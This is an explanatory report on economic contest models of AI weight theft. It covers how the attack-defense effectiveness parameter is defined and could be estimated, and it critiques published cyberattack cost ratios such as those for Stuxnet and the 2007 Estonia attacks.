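# Estimating the Cost-Effectiveness of Attack and Defense in Models of AI Weight Theft

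## What the effectiveness parameter measures in models of AI theft

A trained AI model consists largely of its weights, the learned numbers that hold its abilities. Learning them takes an enormous amount of computation, but they are stored in a file, and anyone who copies the file can run the model. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a paper on how the US government would handle AI-related security threats, quotes a report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research institute RAND on why weights deserve special protection. The weights are the product of computing power, processed data and algorithmic improvements that the developer has already paid for, and in some cases a thief could use the full model for a tiny fraction of what it cost to train.

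A rival who wants a leading model can therefore train one or steal one, and the ease of stealing one affects the whole race. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes a dilemma for any American project to build artificial superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). Adversaries may keep pace through espionage, or turn to military force if espionage fails. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) says the prospects of preventing theft depend on the balance between offense and defense in cybersecurity, which it calls "yet unknown". It adds that this balance matters most between powerful states, because their resources are fairly close.

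Economic models of such races can express the balance between attack and defense as a single number, the effectiveness parameter θ (theta), which is the attacker's odds of success when both sides spend the same amount. A θ of 1 means even odds, and a θ of 5 means odds of five to one in the attacker's favor.

### Producing, stealing and guarding

The effectiveness parameter comes from economic models of production versus appropriation. These models drop the traditional assumption that property is secure. Each side divides limited resources among producing things, stealing what others have produced and guarding its own. *Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2006) traces the approach to a neglected 1954 contribution by Trygve Haavelmo and credits its later growth largely to Jack Hirshleifer and Herschel Grossman. In an early model of technology from this literature, *Inventing or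 Spying?* (Cozzi, 2001), research workers spend part of their time searching for each other's unpatented hints instead of creating their own.

Grossman and Kim (1995), in *Swords or Plowshares?*, drew the distinction on which θ rests. They separated offensive weapons, the instruments of predation, from fortifications, which only protect. Grossman, in *The Creation of Effective Property Rights* (2001), set out the corresponding security function with small letters for the two efforts. With capitals, the fraction of the property that the owner keeps is

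p = 1 / (1 + θG/H)

where G is the predator's effort and H is the owner's fortification. If G equals H, the owner keeps 1/(1 + θ) and the thief takes the rest: 33% when θ is 0.5, 50% when θ is 1, and 83% when θ is 5.

Grossman describes the function as a black box. It relates effort to outcome without specifying how anyone challenges or defends a claim, so hacking a network and bribing an employee would both count simply as effort. For the same reason, θ covers both technology and, in Grossman's account, social institutions such as legal ownership or an informal norm of respecting other people's claims.

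Grossman restricts θ to values below 1, which gives the defender an advantage from the start. The restriction is there to rule out a case in which an owner could end up with more by handing its property to the other side and then challenging for it. No similar restriction applies to model weights, so whether θ exceeds 1 is an empirical question.

### From a share of the prize to a chance of theft

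A harvest can be divided, but a thief who carries off a third of a weight file does not get a third of a working model. The formula survives the change because it has always had two readings. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, pointed out that a party's success can stand either for its share of a prize or for its probability of winning the whole. On the second reading the function is a contest success function, a formula that turns attack effort and defense effort into the attacker's chance of success:

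q = θG / (H + θG)

Here q is the probability that a theft succeeds over some stated period, and 33%, 50% and 83% become chances instead of shares.

In Grossman's model, each side loses whatever the other captures. But someone who copies weights leaves the original in place, so the owner loses exclusive possession, which may be worth far more or far less to the owner than the copy is worth to the thief. A model of weight theft therefore needs separate values for the owner's loss and the thief's gain, in addition to the probability.

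The effectiveness parameter, θ, also needs a unit for effort. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), which uses a contest function for the probability of a cyber breach, measures both sides' efforts as dimensionless intensities of AI deployment and leaves converting budgets into intensities to a separate function. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, list resources, capabilities and lost utility as possible measures, and observe that dollars are easier to measure than utility but may need extra assumptions to be relevant to theory. If effort is measured in dollars, θ also reflects differences in price. For example, if the attacker's engineers cost half as much as the owner's and are equally good, each attack dollar buys twice the effort, and θ in the formula above is twice what it would be at equal wages.

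### The decisiveness exponent and the even-odds ratio

So far, doubling the ratio of attack to defense doubles the thief's odds. Hirshleifer's version is more flexible, because it raises the ratio of the two efforts to a power m. With θ included, the attacker's odds are

q / (1 − q) = θ(G/H)^m

The decisiveness exponent m determines how strongly the odds respond to relative spending. If θ = 1 and the attacker spends twice as much as the owner, the theft succeeds 59% of the time when m is 0.5, 67% when m is 1 and 89% when m is 3. As m grows without limit, the side that spends more always wins. Garfinkel and Skaperdas report a derivation by Hao Jia in which m measures noise, and a high value means that luck plays little part in deciding the winner.

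Garfinkel and Skaperdas call m the "effectiveness" of conflict, while Grossman uses "effectiveness" for θ. The position of θ also varies. Hirshleifer left θ out for simplicity but suggested adjusting each side's effort by a coefficient, which would put the coefficient inside the power. Häfner and Nöldeke (2016), in *Payoff Shares in Two-Player Contests*, place their coefficients outside the power, as in the equation above. θ equals the odds at equal spending for every value of m only when it is outside the power.

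Setting the odds to one and solving for G/H gives the even-odds spending ratio, θ^(−1/m). This is how much an attacker must spend per dollar of defense to succeed half the time.

| θ | Chance of theft at equal spending | Even-odds ratio, m = 0.5 | Even-odds ratio, m = 1 | Even-odds ratio, m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 83% | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.45 |

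The table can also be read in reverse, from a cost ratio to θ. Suppose an analyst learns that attackers reach even odds by spending one-fifth as much as defenders. Then θ is 5 if m is 1, about 2.2 if m is 0.5, and 25 if m is 2. An analyst who knows only the cost ratio can tell whether θ is above or below 1 but not how large it is, which is one of several difficulties in estimating it.

The ratio form awkwardly implies that an owner who spends nothing is certain to lose to anyone who spends a dollar. Hirshleifer preferred a function of the difference between the two efforts for contests with refuges and imperfect information, and kept the ratio for near-ideal conditions such as full information. Weight theft hardly meets that condition, since neither side sees the other's preparations. Still, the ratio form is a reasonable working choice when both parties spend heavily, because the zero-spending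 case then matters little, but it is a poor guide to what would happen if either budget fell close to zero.

### Deterrence, theft or waste

The value of θ determines whether a model predicts deterrence, constant theft or wasteful security spending. Changing θ alone can therefore reverse a policy conclusion drawn from such a model.

For example, suppose m is 1, a successful theft is worth V to the thief and costs the owner V, and the owner commits its security budget first. The thief's first dollar brings an expected gain of θV/H, so attacking stops being worthwhile once H reaches θV. At θ = 0.5, the owner's best choice is to spend half of V, which deters any attack. At θ = 1, full deterrence would cost all of V, so the owner spends only a quarter of V. The thief also spends a quarter, and half of attempted thefts succeed. At θ = 5, the owner spends 5% of V, the thief spends 9%, and 90% of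 attempted thefts succeed.

This result depends on the order of moves. Hirshleifer showed that when both sides choose simultaneously, the ratio form never yields peace, because even the smallest effort wins all of an undefended prize. Grossman gets deterrence only when the owner moves first and irreversibly and θ is small enough. For simultaneous choices and equal valuations, Häfner and Nöldeke derive the share of the prize's value that the two sides together waste on the contest. In the notation used here, that share is 2θm/(1 + θ)². It is largest when the sides are evenly matched (θ = 1), where it equals one half if m = 1.

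Deterrence has drawbacks even where it works. Grossman and Kim (1995), in *Predation and Accumulation*, modeled two dynasties, one a potential predator on the other. While the predator is relatively poor, the prey tolerates some predation. Later generations find their property so insecure that deterrence is worthwhile, but they then accumulate productive capital more slowly than the generation before them. Anderton and Carter (1997), in *An Experimental Test of a Predator-Prey Model of Conflict*, tested the prediction that appropriation moves from zero to full to partial predation as offense becomes more effective. Their subjects converged substantially on the predicted behavior within eight decision periods. This is modest evidence for the strategic reasoning in these models, but it doesn't establish the value of θ outside the laboratory, because researchers choose that value in an experiment.

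### Four meanings of "offense-dominant"

Writers on cybersecurity often call the field offense-dominant, and they do not all mean the same thing.

The simplest meaning is that θ exceeds 1, so the attacker is more likely than not to succeed at equal spending. The even-odds spending ratio is then below 1, whatever the value of m. Garfinkel and Dafoe define two general measures corresponding to these quantities. "Success-from-a-ratio" is how well the attacker does at a fixed ratio of investments. "Ratio-for-success" is the defender's investment divided by the minimum the attacker must invest to reach a given level of success. When that level is one half, this measure is the inverse of the even-odds ratio, so a larger number means an easier attack.

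In another common sense, offense dominates if one more dollar of attack raises the chance of theft by more than one more dollar of defense lowers it. In the ratio form, an extra attack dollar adds m·q(1 − q)/G to the probability, and an extra defense dollar subtracts m·q(1 − q)/H. The ratio of these effects is H/G, which does not depend on θ, so an extra dollar does more for whichever side is spending less. Suppose an owner spends $100 million, a thief spends $10 million, θ is 0.5 and m is 1. The chance of theft is 4.8%. Another million on attack raises it by about 0.45 percentage points, while another million on defense lowers it by about 0.045. The attacker's extra dollar has ten times the effect of the defender's, even though the contest favors the defender by the first test.

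In Häfner and Nöldeke's equilibrium, two sides that value the prize equally spend equal amounts, however large an advantage one of them has. Anyone inferring θ from observed budgets therefore could not take equal spending as a sign that the contest is balanced.

A strategist may care more about profit than about the odds of winning, and compare what each side gains with what it spends. Rebecca Slayton's study of the Stuxnet attack on Iran's Natanz nuclear facility takes this approach. When the prize is worth the same to both sides, value minus cost and the θ test favor the same side: in Häfner and Nöldeke's equilibrium, the side with the advantage also earns the larger net payoff. When the sides value the prize differently, the two measures can give different results. Suppose both sides spend $100 million at θ = 0.5. If the weights are worth $1 billion to the thief, a one-third chance of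 getting them yields an expected profit of about $233 million. If exclusive possession is worth only $120 million to the owner, perhaps because a better model will replace this one within months, defense preserves $80 million of expected value at a cost of $100 million. Attack is then profitable and defense is not, although the defender wins two contests out of three. Such cases are realistic for model weights because a thief copies them and the owner keeps the original, so the thief's gain can differ from the owner's loss.

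The remaining meaning is which side gains when both budgets grow together. The ratio form assumes that neither side gains if the budgets grow by the same factor. If G and H both double, G/H and the probability of theft don't change. Garfinkel and Skaperdas suggest that much of this property's popularity may come from its analytical convenience, which is not evidence that real contests have it.

Garfinkel and Dafoe object to definitions of the offense-defense balance on which an attacker who needs $3 million against a $1 million defense must need exactly $6 million against a $2 million defense. In their model of cyberattack, both sides search for software flaws, and the attacker acquires a zero-day (a flaw unknown to the software's maker) whenever it finds a flaw the defender has missed. With N flaws in total, attack effort A and defense effort D, and neither effort above N, the expected number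 of zero-days is A(N − D)/N. If there are ten flaws and each side spends one unit of effort, the attacker can expect 0.9 zero-days. That number rises to 2.5 at five units each, falls back to 0.9 at nine, and reaches zero at ten. Equal increases in effort therefore help the attacker at first, then help the defender once it has found more than half the flaws.

The late advantage to defense depends on a finite stock of flaws and on no new ones arriving during the contest. A company that rewrites its software every week may never reach it. The model also counts zero-days rather than successful thefts. The early and late phases still matter for AI because better tools for finding flaws act like larger budgets on both sides at once. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that such tools might also make the two sides' discoveries overlap more, which would favor the defender. If they are right about scaling, a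 value of θ measured at one level of spending may not hold at ten times that level, even if the ratio between the two sides stays the same. As late as 2006, Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates of these functions for any form of conflict.

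## How to write the estimating equation and what data it needs

Economists have since estimated contest success functions for a few kinds of contest, mainly battles and professional sport. The same approach would work for theft if the data existed. Taking logarithms of both sides of the odds equation turns it into a straight line:

log[q/(1 − q)] = log θ + m·log(G/H)

As before, q is the chance of theft, G is attack spending and H is defense spending. The decisiveness exponent m is the slope of the line. The effectiveness parameter θ sets the line's height where the two sides spend the same, because log(1) is zero. An analyst could estimate θ and m by logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes. This would require a list of attempted thefts showing whether each one succeeded and how much each side spent.

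### Why one success rate is not enough

An even-odds spending ratio alone cannot determine θ, because it gives only one point on a line. If attackers who spend $10 million succeed half the time against developers who spend $500 million, a ratio of 0.02, then θ = 50^m, which is 50 if m is 1 but about 7 if m is 0.5.

A second success rate, measured at a different spending ratio, would determine m. If the same attackers target developers who spend only $100 million, they should succeed 83% of the time if m is 1 but 69% of the time if m is 0.5. In general, m is the change in the log odds of success divided by the change in log(G/H). Distinguishing 69% from 83% at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power takes about 75 attempts at the second spending ratio, even if the first success rate is known exactly. The public record is unlikely to contain 75 comparable attempts to steal frontier model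 weights.

The list must also contain both successes and failures. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2013) explain in *Contest functions* that if one group of contestants wins every contest against another, the data put no upper limit on its advantage. A list of AI developers with no known thefts would push the estimate of θ toward zero, and a list of publicized breaches, which leaves out failed attempts, would push it toward infinity.

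Another difficulty is that θ describes equal spending, while realistic thieves spend far less than their targets. In the example, the analyst has to extend the line from a spending ratio of 0.02 to 1, so an error of only 0.1 in m changes θ by a factor of about 1.5. The even-odds spending ratio, 0.02, avoids this problem because the analyst observed it directly. A race model in which attackers always spend about 2% of what defenders spend could therefore predict well even with a poor estimate of θ, provided that θ and m come from the same fit.

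### Ratios or differences

The straight line in log(G/H) is itself an assumption. Its main rival is the difference form, also called the logit form, in which spending enters in dollars instead of logarithms:

log[q/(1 − q)] = c + k(G − H)

In the ratio form with m = 1, doubling the defense budget halves the odds of theft, whether the budget goes from $5 million to $10 million or from $500 million to $1 billion. In the difference form, each extra million dollars changes the odds by the same proportion, so an attacker with $10 million facing a $500 million defense would have the same odds of success as one with $510 million facing a $1 billion defense. The difference form seems implausible for security, because the first few million dollars probably buy the most basic protections.

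Both forms have some theoretical support. Jia and colleagues show that the ratio form can follow from random performance, general axioms, the choices of a contest designer, or explicit models of search and inference. In the random-performance version, each side's result depends on its effort and its luck, and the better result wins. Given particular distributions of luck, the ratio form follows if luck multiplies effort, and the difference form follows if luck is added to effort. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a tutorial on contest games, describes the ratio form with an exponent of 1 as well suited to cybersecurity investment, where partial rewards and smoothly diminishing returns are appropriate. Weight theft offers no partial rewards, so only the diminishing-returns reason applies to it.

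The evidence from other contests is mixed. *Technologies of Conflict* (Jia and Skaperdas, 2011) reports that the ratio form fitted data on seventeenth-century European wars, but that the probit form fitted best in a study of basketball games. The probit form is a close relative of the difference form, with normally distributed luck. The paper also notes that much of the best-known data on battles gives only the ratio of the two sides' strength, so it can't be used to test the difference form. Published cost ratios for cyberattacks have the same limitation.

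The ratio form can be repaired where it is least plausible, at zero spending. Yu (2026), in *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts*, derives from axioms a version in which each side begins with a constant that does not depend on its effort. Applied to theft, the odds become

q/(1 − q) = (b₁ + θG^m)/(b₂ + H^m)

where b₁ might represent the chance of a careless leak that costs a thief nothing, and b₂ the protection that a developer gets from its cloud provider without paying extra. An owner who spends nothing no longer loses for certain. But there are now four unknowns instead of two, and the log odds are no longer a straight line in log(G/H).

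### A defense that attackers erode

James Bono's model in *The Adversarial Discount* also begins with a chance of breach that exists before any new spending. It then adds AI on both sides. If a and d are the intensities with which the attacker and the defender use AI, the probability of a breach is

q = q₀h(a) / [q₀h(a) + (1 − q₀)(1 + δ(a)·d·s)]

The baseline probability is q₀. The function h(a) starts at 1 and rises as AI makes attacks stronger. The function δ(a) measures how effective defensive AI is and falls as attackers adapt to the defenses. The last term, s, scales the defender's effectiveness.

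Bono summarizes the contest with an "arms race ratio", R. It divides the increase in breach probability from a little more attacker AI by the decrease from a little more defender AI:

R = h′(a)(1 + δ(a)·d·s) / (h(a)·δ(a)·s) + |δ′(a)|·d / δ(a)

When R is above 1, one more unit of AI has a larger effect for the attacker than for the defender. The second term is an "erosion premium", which grows with d because a larger defense gives the attacker more to erode.

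An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Let q₀ be 10%, h(a) = √(1 + a), δ(a) = 2/(1 + a) and s = 1. Before either side uses AI, R is 0.25, so the defender's first unit has four times the effect of the attacker's. If the defender alone moves to d = 3, the chance of a breach falls to 1.6%, but R rises to 4.75. If the attacker then moves to a = 3, the chance of a breach rises to 8.2%, compared with 3.1% without erosion.

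No single value of θ can describe such a contest, because the effect of defense depends on what the attacker has deployed. Estimating h and δ would also require measuring AI use on both sides. A simpler precaution is not to pool data from periods with different technology. Jia and Skaperdas discuss the same problem for war, where one study divides the years since 1600 into seven periods of combat technology. Breach records from before attackers had capable AI may be of little use for estimating θ today.

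### Many paths and one open door

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on how AI affects poorly defended organizations, points to a basic asymmetry. An attacker can use any flaw that the defender has missed, while the defender has to look for all of them. If path i gives a thief a chance pᵢ of success, and the paths are independent, the chance that at least one works is

q = 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ)

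where Π means multiplying the terms for all the paths together.

This can be combined with the ratio form. Suppose there are n identical paths, both sides spread their money evenly over them, and the exponent m is 1 on each. If θₚ is the effectiveness parameter on a single path, the overall odds of theft are (1 + θₚG/H)ⁿ − 1. With θₚ = 0.05 and equal spending, the defender holds any one path 95% of the time, but with 20 such paths the thief succeeds 62% of the time. The overall θ is then 1.65, so the contest as a whole is offense-dominant even though each path favors the defender. The overall exponent also rises, from close to 1 when the attacker spends very little to about 1.5 when spending is equal.

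Independence between paths is a strong assumption, because a security team that notices an attempt on one path can tighten the others. Bono finds that when information from each path fully informs detection on the rest, the number of paths no longer affects the arms race ratio. Theft may also require several steps in a row, in which case counting the paths without counting the steps would overstate θ. If a thief has to enter the network, reach the weights and remove a very large file, and each step works half the time, the whole operation succeeds 12.5% of the time.

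### Attack as a race to find flaws

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) gives θ a more concrete meaning. In a Stackelberg model, one side commits first and the other responds. Here the defender commits to a level of testing and repair, and the attacker then decides how hard to search for a flaw. The attacker compromises the system if it finds the flaw first, and loses the opportunity if the defender does. If the attacker discovers flaws at an average rate A and the defender at an average rate D, with exponentially distributed waiting times, the attacker finds the flaw first with probability A/(A + D).

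Algebraically, this is the ratio form with m = 1. If both rates were proportional to spending, θ would be the attacker's discovery rate per dollar divided by the defender's. An analyst could then estimate θ from how quickly each side finds flaws, without observing any thefts. Majumdar and Chavan also give the defender some discovery capability at zero additional investment, which works like the constant b₂ above. The exponential assumption is restrictive because it implies that a team that has searched for a year is no closer to finding the flaw than one that has just started.

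The model suits weight theft less well in how it treats the period after a compromise. In the model, the attacker benefits as long as the flaw remains usable, so faster repair makes attacking less attractive. Attacking stops being worthwhile once the product of the defender's discovery and repair rates reaches a threshold, which rises with the attacker's benefit and search productivity and falls with the cost of searching. But a thief who has copied the weights keeps them after the repair, so quick repair would deter theft only if it came before the copying was finished. Majumdar and Chavan describe their parameter values as illustrative and not calibrated to attack data, so the model can help identify what to measure but doesn't provide an estimate of θ.

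### Hidden effort and look-alike models

Every form of the equation requires measuring effort, which Jia and colleagues regard as one of the main obstacles to estimating contest functions. Researchers who study war use troop numbers or casualties as proxies for effort, but these miss much of what decides battles. In one study that Jia and Skaperdas summarize, an advantage in leadership raised the attacker's chance of winning by about 45 percentage points and an advantage in intelligence by 26.

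Cyber data are worse, because attackers conceal their budgets and defenders publish little about theirs. *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024) notes that few studies analyze how much firms actually invest in cybersecurity. A dollar figure would also hide how well the money is used. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024), a review of 18 studies of security measures, concludes that how an organization implements a measure matters more than whether the organization has it.

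Random error in the measured spending ratio flattens the fitted line, even in a large sample. If half of the variation in measured log(G/H) is noise, an ordinary regression will estimate m at half its true value. For data centered on the earlier example, a true m of 1 and a true θ of 50 would be estimated as roughly 0.5 and 7. Since attackers usually spend less than defenders, noisy data will tend to make θ look smaller than it is.

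The choice of form is a separate problem because, according to Jia and colleagues, the ratio, logit and probit forms have been almost impossible to tell apart with real data. One survey they cite concluded that a reliable test would need an unrealistic amount of data. Yet the forms can give very different answers at equal spending. For example, suppose an attacker who spends $10 million succeeds 50% of the time against a $500 million defense and 83% of the time against a $100 million defense. The ratio and difference forms both fit these observations exactly, but the attacker's odds of success at equal spending are 50 under the ratio form (θ = 50) and about 7 under the difference form.

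Jia and Skaperdas describe a more general equation that contains both forms as special cases, so an analyst can fit it to the data to see which form is closer. This would be the best approach with enough contests. With a handful, an analyst can only calculate θ under both forms and treat the difference between the two estimates as part of the uncertainty.

### Why firms that spend more can report more breaches

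Firms with valuable data attract more attacks and buy more protection, and many firms buy protection after an attack. Firms with better monitoring also notice intrusions that others miss. Security spending and recorded breaches can therefore rise together even if all of the spending helps prevent breaches. Economists call this problem endogeneity, which means that the supposed cause is correlated with other influences on the outcome, or is affected by the outcome itself.

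Studies of cyber risk have repeatedly run into this problem. Woods and Böhme's (2021) review of the field, *SoK*, shows how simple statistics produce spurious results in which more security spending or more diligent updating goes with more compromises. They find that security does help explain which organizations are compromised once studies account for threat and exposure. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) cites a study in which security investment reduced breaches at less digitalized organizations but increased them at highly digitalized ones. *Digital Adoption and Cyber Security* (2025) found that, among Canadian businesses, large firms were about 6 percentage points more likely to report an incident, while no specific security technology had a significant effect by itself.

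*Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, by Gandal, Moore and colleagues, is the most direct attempt to separate cause from response. It analyzes a compulsory government survey that asked Israeli firms about 20 security measures and about attacks in the previous 12 months. In a plain regression on 993 firms, each additional measure was associated with a 2.3 percentage point higher chance of an incident.

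Gandal and colleagues then used an instrumental variable, which affects a firm's security but is otherwise unrelated to whether the firm suffers an incident. Their instrument was whether the firm said it had fully implemented a government security directive from 2017, well before the incidents. The sign of the estimate reversed, and each additional measure now lowered the chance of an incident by 4.7 percentage points. For the riskiest firms, adopting six basic measures cut that chance from 80% to 42%.

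This is good evidence that the plain regression was misleading, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The estimate of 4.7 points has a standard error of 2.8. Gandal and colleagues argue that the true effect is probably larger, because some firms may have followed the directive only after an attack. But firms that take a directive seriously may also run their defenses more carefully in ways the survey did not count, which would make the measures look more effective than they are.

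The result also cannot be used to estimate m. The fall from 80% to 42% cuts the odds of an incident by a factor of about 5.5, but the survey counted measures rather than spending, so it gives no corresponding change in H. Its definition of an incident also includes attempts that the firm's security staff dealt with, so 42% is not the success rate of attacks.

Attackers also adjust their effort in response to the defense. With the baseline values in Majumdar and Chavan's model, raising the defender's discovery rate from 0.25 to 1 leads the attacker to search harder, and the chance of compromise falls from 75% to 50%. Raising the rate further to 2.25 leads the attacker to search less, and the chance falls to 25%. An analyst who didn't observe the attacker's effort would estimate m at about 0.8 from the first change and 1.4 from the second, although the true value is 1 in both cases. At a rate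 of 4 the attacker stops trying, so data on attempted attacks would omit the best-defended targets.

One remedy is to discard observations in which the contest's progress changed the contestants' effort. In the basketball study, the researcher dropped games in which one team led by 20 points or more after three quarters, because coaches then tend to rest their best players. The cyber equivalent is to exclude security spending after the defender detected the intrusion. Having someone other than the two contestants set the budgets, as in a controlled trial, is better still.

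Success rates from ordinary firms also need adjusting before they are applied to frontier developers, because a defense's effectiveness depends on who is attacking. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* describes a Microsoft study in which requiring a second proof of identity at login reduced the risk to individual accounts by 99%. In a study by the insurance broker Marsh, the same measure was the least effective of eleven. The review suggests that Marsh's larger clients may face more sophisticated attackers. A θ estimated from attacks by ordinary criminals could therefore be far too low for a state intelligence service.

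### The four inputs

A usable estimate of θ and m requires data on attack spending (G), defense spending (H), and the success rate, and the ratio of G to H must vary across the data. G and H must cover the same contest over the same period. If G is the cost of one operation and H is a year's security budget, θ will depend on how many operations the developer faces in a year.

RAND's classification is a natural starting point for G and H. It sorts attack operations into five tiers of operational capacity, from an amateur (OC1) to a top-priority state operation (OC5), and protection into five matching security levels (SL1 to SL5). Variation is the hardest input to find outside a cyber range, a simulated network built for testing attackers or defenders. Without variation, an analyst has to assume m and report θ for a range of values of m.

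| Input | What to measure | Best available source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack spending (G) | Cost of an operation, including staff, tools and failed attempts | Budgets for RAND's operational capacity tiers, checked against prices for zero-days | Shows what a type of attacker could spend, not what a particular attacker did spend |
| Defense spending (H) | Cost of protecting the weights over the same period | Developers' security spending and staffing, compared with what RAND's security levels require | Company-wide budgets also pay for protecting other things |
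| Success rate (q) | Successful thefts divided by all attempts | Authorized test intrusions and breach records | Tests may stop short of theft, and records omit undetected thefts and many failures |
| Variation in G/H | Success rates at two or more well-separated spending ratios | Cyber range trials in which researchers set the defenses and the attacker's budget | Simulated networks may be easier or harder to attack than a developer's own |

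## Published cost ratios of cyberattack and defense

The quickest way to fill in θ would be to copy a published cost ratio. Several of the most quotable ones come from a single master's thesis, *Offense-defense balance in cyberspace* (Malone, 2012), which found that defense cost more than attack in every case it examined. For each dollar spent on attack, defense cost $1.32 in a basic model, $131 across the US economy, $424 in the 2007 attacks on Estonia, and about $7 for Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged uranium centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant.

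If these were even-odds spending ratios, they would imply values of θ from 1.3 to 424 when m is 1. But Malone reports no success rates, so there is no evidence that the odds were even. The numbers describe only what each side spent, and they depend heavily on what Malone counted.

### What Malone counted

| Case | Attack cost | Defense cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model, cheapest attacker and defender | $27,070: a quarter of one person's year, a computer, cheap software | $35,625: a third of one employee's year, security equipment and software | 1 to 1.32 |
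| US economy | $11 billion: about 85,600 assumed attackers | $1.8 trillion: 5.7 million firms | 1 to 131 |
| Estonia, 2007 | $72,000: about four weeks of rented attack networks | $30.5 million: a year of security for the government, two banks and three news organizations | 1 to 424 |
| Stuxnet | $4.7 million: ten people for four years, their computing, one centrifuge, 25% extra for secrecy | $34.3 million: a year of security for Iran's nuclear program, guards included | 1 to 7.3 |

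The basic model adds up wages, hardware and software. Malone leaves out training, assuming it costs both sides the same. Wages make up 84% of the cheapest defense and 99% of the cheapest attack, so the ratio depends almost entirely on the hours Malone assumed each side works. If the attacker worked a third of the year, like the defender, instead of a quarter, the ratio would be 1 to 0.99.

Malone also left out zero-days because few attackers use them, although the thesis quotes prices from $5,000 to $250,000. Adding a single zero-day that costs more than about $8,600 would make the cheapest attack more expensive than the cheapest defense. Malone gets a ratio of 1 to 50 by pairing the cheapest attacker with the most expensive defender, but the model doesn't show whether that attacker could get in. Garfinkel and Dafoe showed that the balance between attack and defense can shift when both budgets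 grow together, so a ratio based on a $35,000 defense may not hold for one that costs hundreds of millions.

The ratio for the whole economy is the basic ratio multiplied by an assumed number of victims per attacker. Malone took Symantec's count of 82 targeted attacks a day, which appears to be a total for all companies, and applied it to each of 5.7 million US firms. Malone then used the time an automated scan takes to calculate that these 470 million daily attacks would need about 85,600 attackers, or one for every 67 firms. Multiplying 67 by the ratios for cheap and expensive operations (1.32 and 2.62) gives 88 and 175, and their average is the published 131. The implied defense bill of $1.8 trillion, which Malone concedes seems high, is about 20 times the $86 billion that a forecast cited in the thesis gave for security spending in 2016. A ratio based on 67 firms per attacker does not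 apply to a contest between one thief and one AI developer.

In Estonia, attackers flooded government, bank and news websites with traffic for several weeks after the government moved a Soviet war memorial. Malone priced the attack as the rent for botnets, networks of hijacked computers. The defense figure consists of whole annual security budgets, most of it estimated by applying US government percentages to Estonian public spending. Comparing four weeks of attack with four weeks of defense would cut the ratio from 424 to about 33. Even then, the defense budgets cover protection against every kind of attack, including theft, while the botnet rent covers only blocking websites.

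The defense figure for Stuxnet starts from an estimate of Iran's yearly nuclear budget. Malone averaged three guesses, which range from $224 million to $826 million, to get $440 million, and then assumed that Iran spent 7.8% of it on security, the same share as the US National Nuclear Security Administration. That share covers physical protection as well as computers. The US agency spent only about 0.26% of its budget on information security. If Iran spent the same share on information security, it would have spent $1.1 million a year, and the attackers would have outspent the defenders by about four to one.

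Malone also compared four years of attack costs with one year of defense costs. Using four years for both, the ratio is 1 to 29 with physical security included and about 1 to 1 without it. Each of these choices is defensible, and together they determine which side looks cheaper.

### A second account of Stuxnet

Slayton (2017) reached the opposite conclusion about the same operation in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, arguing that Stuxnet very likely cost the attackers, the United States and Israel, much more than it cost Iran. Replying to a reviewer in *Author's Response to Article Review 83* (2017), Slayton put the attackers' spending at hundreds of millions of dollars and Iran's at tens of millions.

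Malone and Slayton both estimate the cost of the defense in the tens of millions of dollars, with Malone's estimate at $34 million. They disagree almost entirely about the cost of the attack, for which Slayton's estimate is at least 20 times Malone's.

Skilled labor dominates the costs in both accounts, but Slayton includes more of it. Slayton's policy brief *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017) gives the examples of hackers who find and exploit zero-days, administrators who run and defend computer systems, and nuclear engineers who understand enrichment and how to disrupt it. The main expense was intelligence on the detailed methods and settings that the Iranians used to control pressure in the centrifuges. Engineers tend to pass on such knowledge in person without storing it on a computer, so collecting it takes human spies, which is costly and risky.

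Malone's estimate of a ten-person team covers little besides the programmers. Malone mentions extensive reconnaissance and tests on live centrifuges, but the only budget item for either is one centrifuge at $20,000. Malone also quotes Symantec's warning that the company's estimate of five to ten core developers excluded management, quality assurance and test systems. The budget also leaves out failed attempts. Slayton points out that successful intruders rarely reveal these, although they are part of the cost of an intrusion.

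Slayton's approach is better for estimating θ, because G should include everything an attacker has to pay for to get a given chance of success. But Slayton calls the totals retrospective order-of-magnitude estimates, and did the analysis largely to show how uncertain such estimates are. Cluley's *Stuxnet* discusses a Dutch media report that put the cost at about $1 billion. Estimates of what one side spent on one of the most closely studied cyber operations therefore range from about $5 million to $1 billion.

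Some of that money had little to do with getting past Iran's defenses. Schneier on Security's *More on Stuxnet* (2013) reports an expert's estimate that well over half of the development cost went into hiding the attack, because the attackers wanted the damage to look like unreliable equipment. Slayton likewise distinguishes between breaching information systems, which can be fairly cheap, and achieving precise physical effects, which is not. A weight thief who wants to stay undetected would still pay for concealment but doesn't need to sabotage machinery, so Stuxnet's cost probably overstates what it takes to copy a file from a similarly protected network.

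### Replies to Slayton

Valeriano (2017), in *Offending and Defending in Cyberspace*, objected that Stuxnet is likely an outlier because it was an enormous operation against an isolated plant with rather cheap security. Slayton answered that a case can deserve study because it is influential, and that Stuxnet caused physical damage through a computer network, which many states want to do. This is a good reason to study Stuxnet, but it does not make the costs typical, so Valeriano's objection still applies to using the ratio elsewhere.

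They also disagreed about whether researchers can estimate an attack's probability of success. Valeriano expected public breach records, wargames and cyber ranges to provide the data. Slayton doubted it, partly because many breaches stay secret. In 2015 an organizer of the National Security Agency's Cyber Defense Exercise told Slayton that the staff did not count intrusion attempts, because dividing an intrusion into separate attempts and recording them would distract the participants. The organizer also thought the exercises too artificial to be a good source of data. Automated attackers can log their own attempts without distracting participants, but artificial networks are still a problem.

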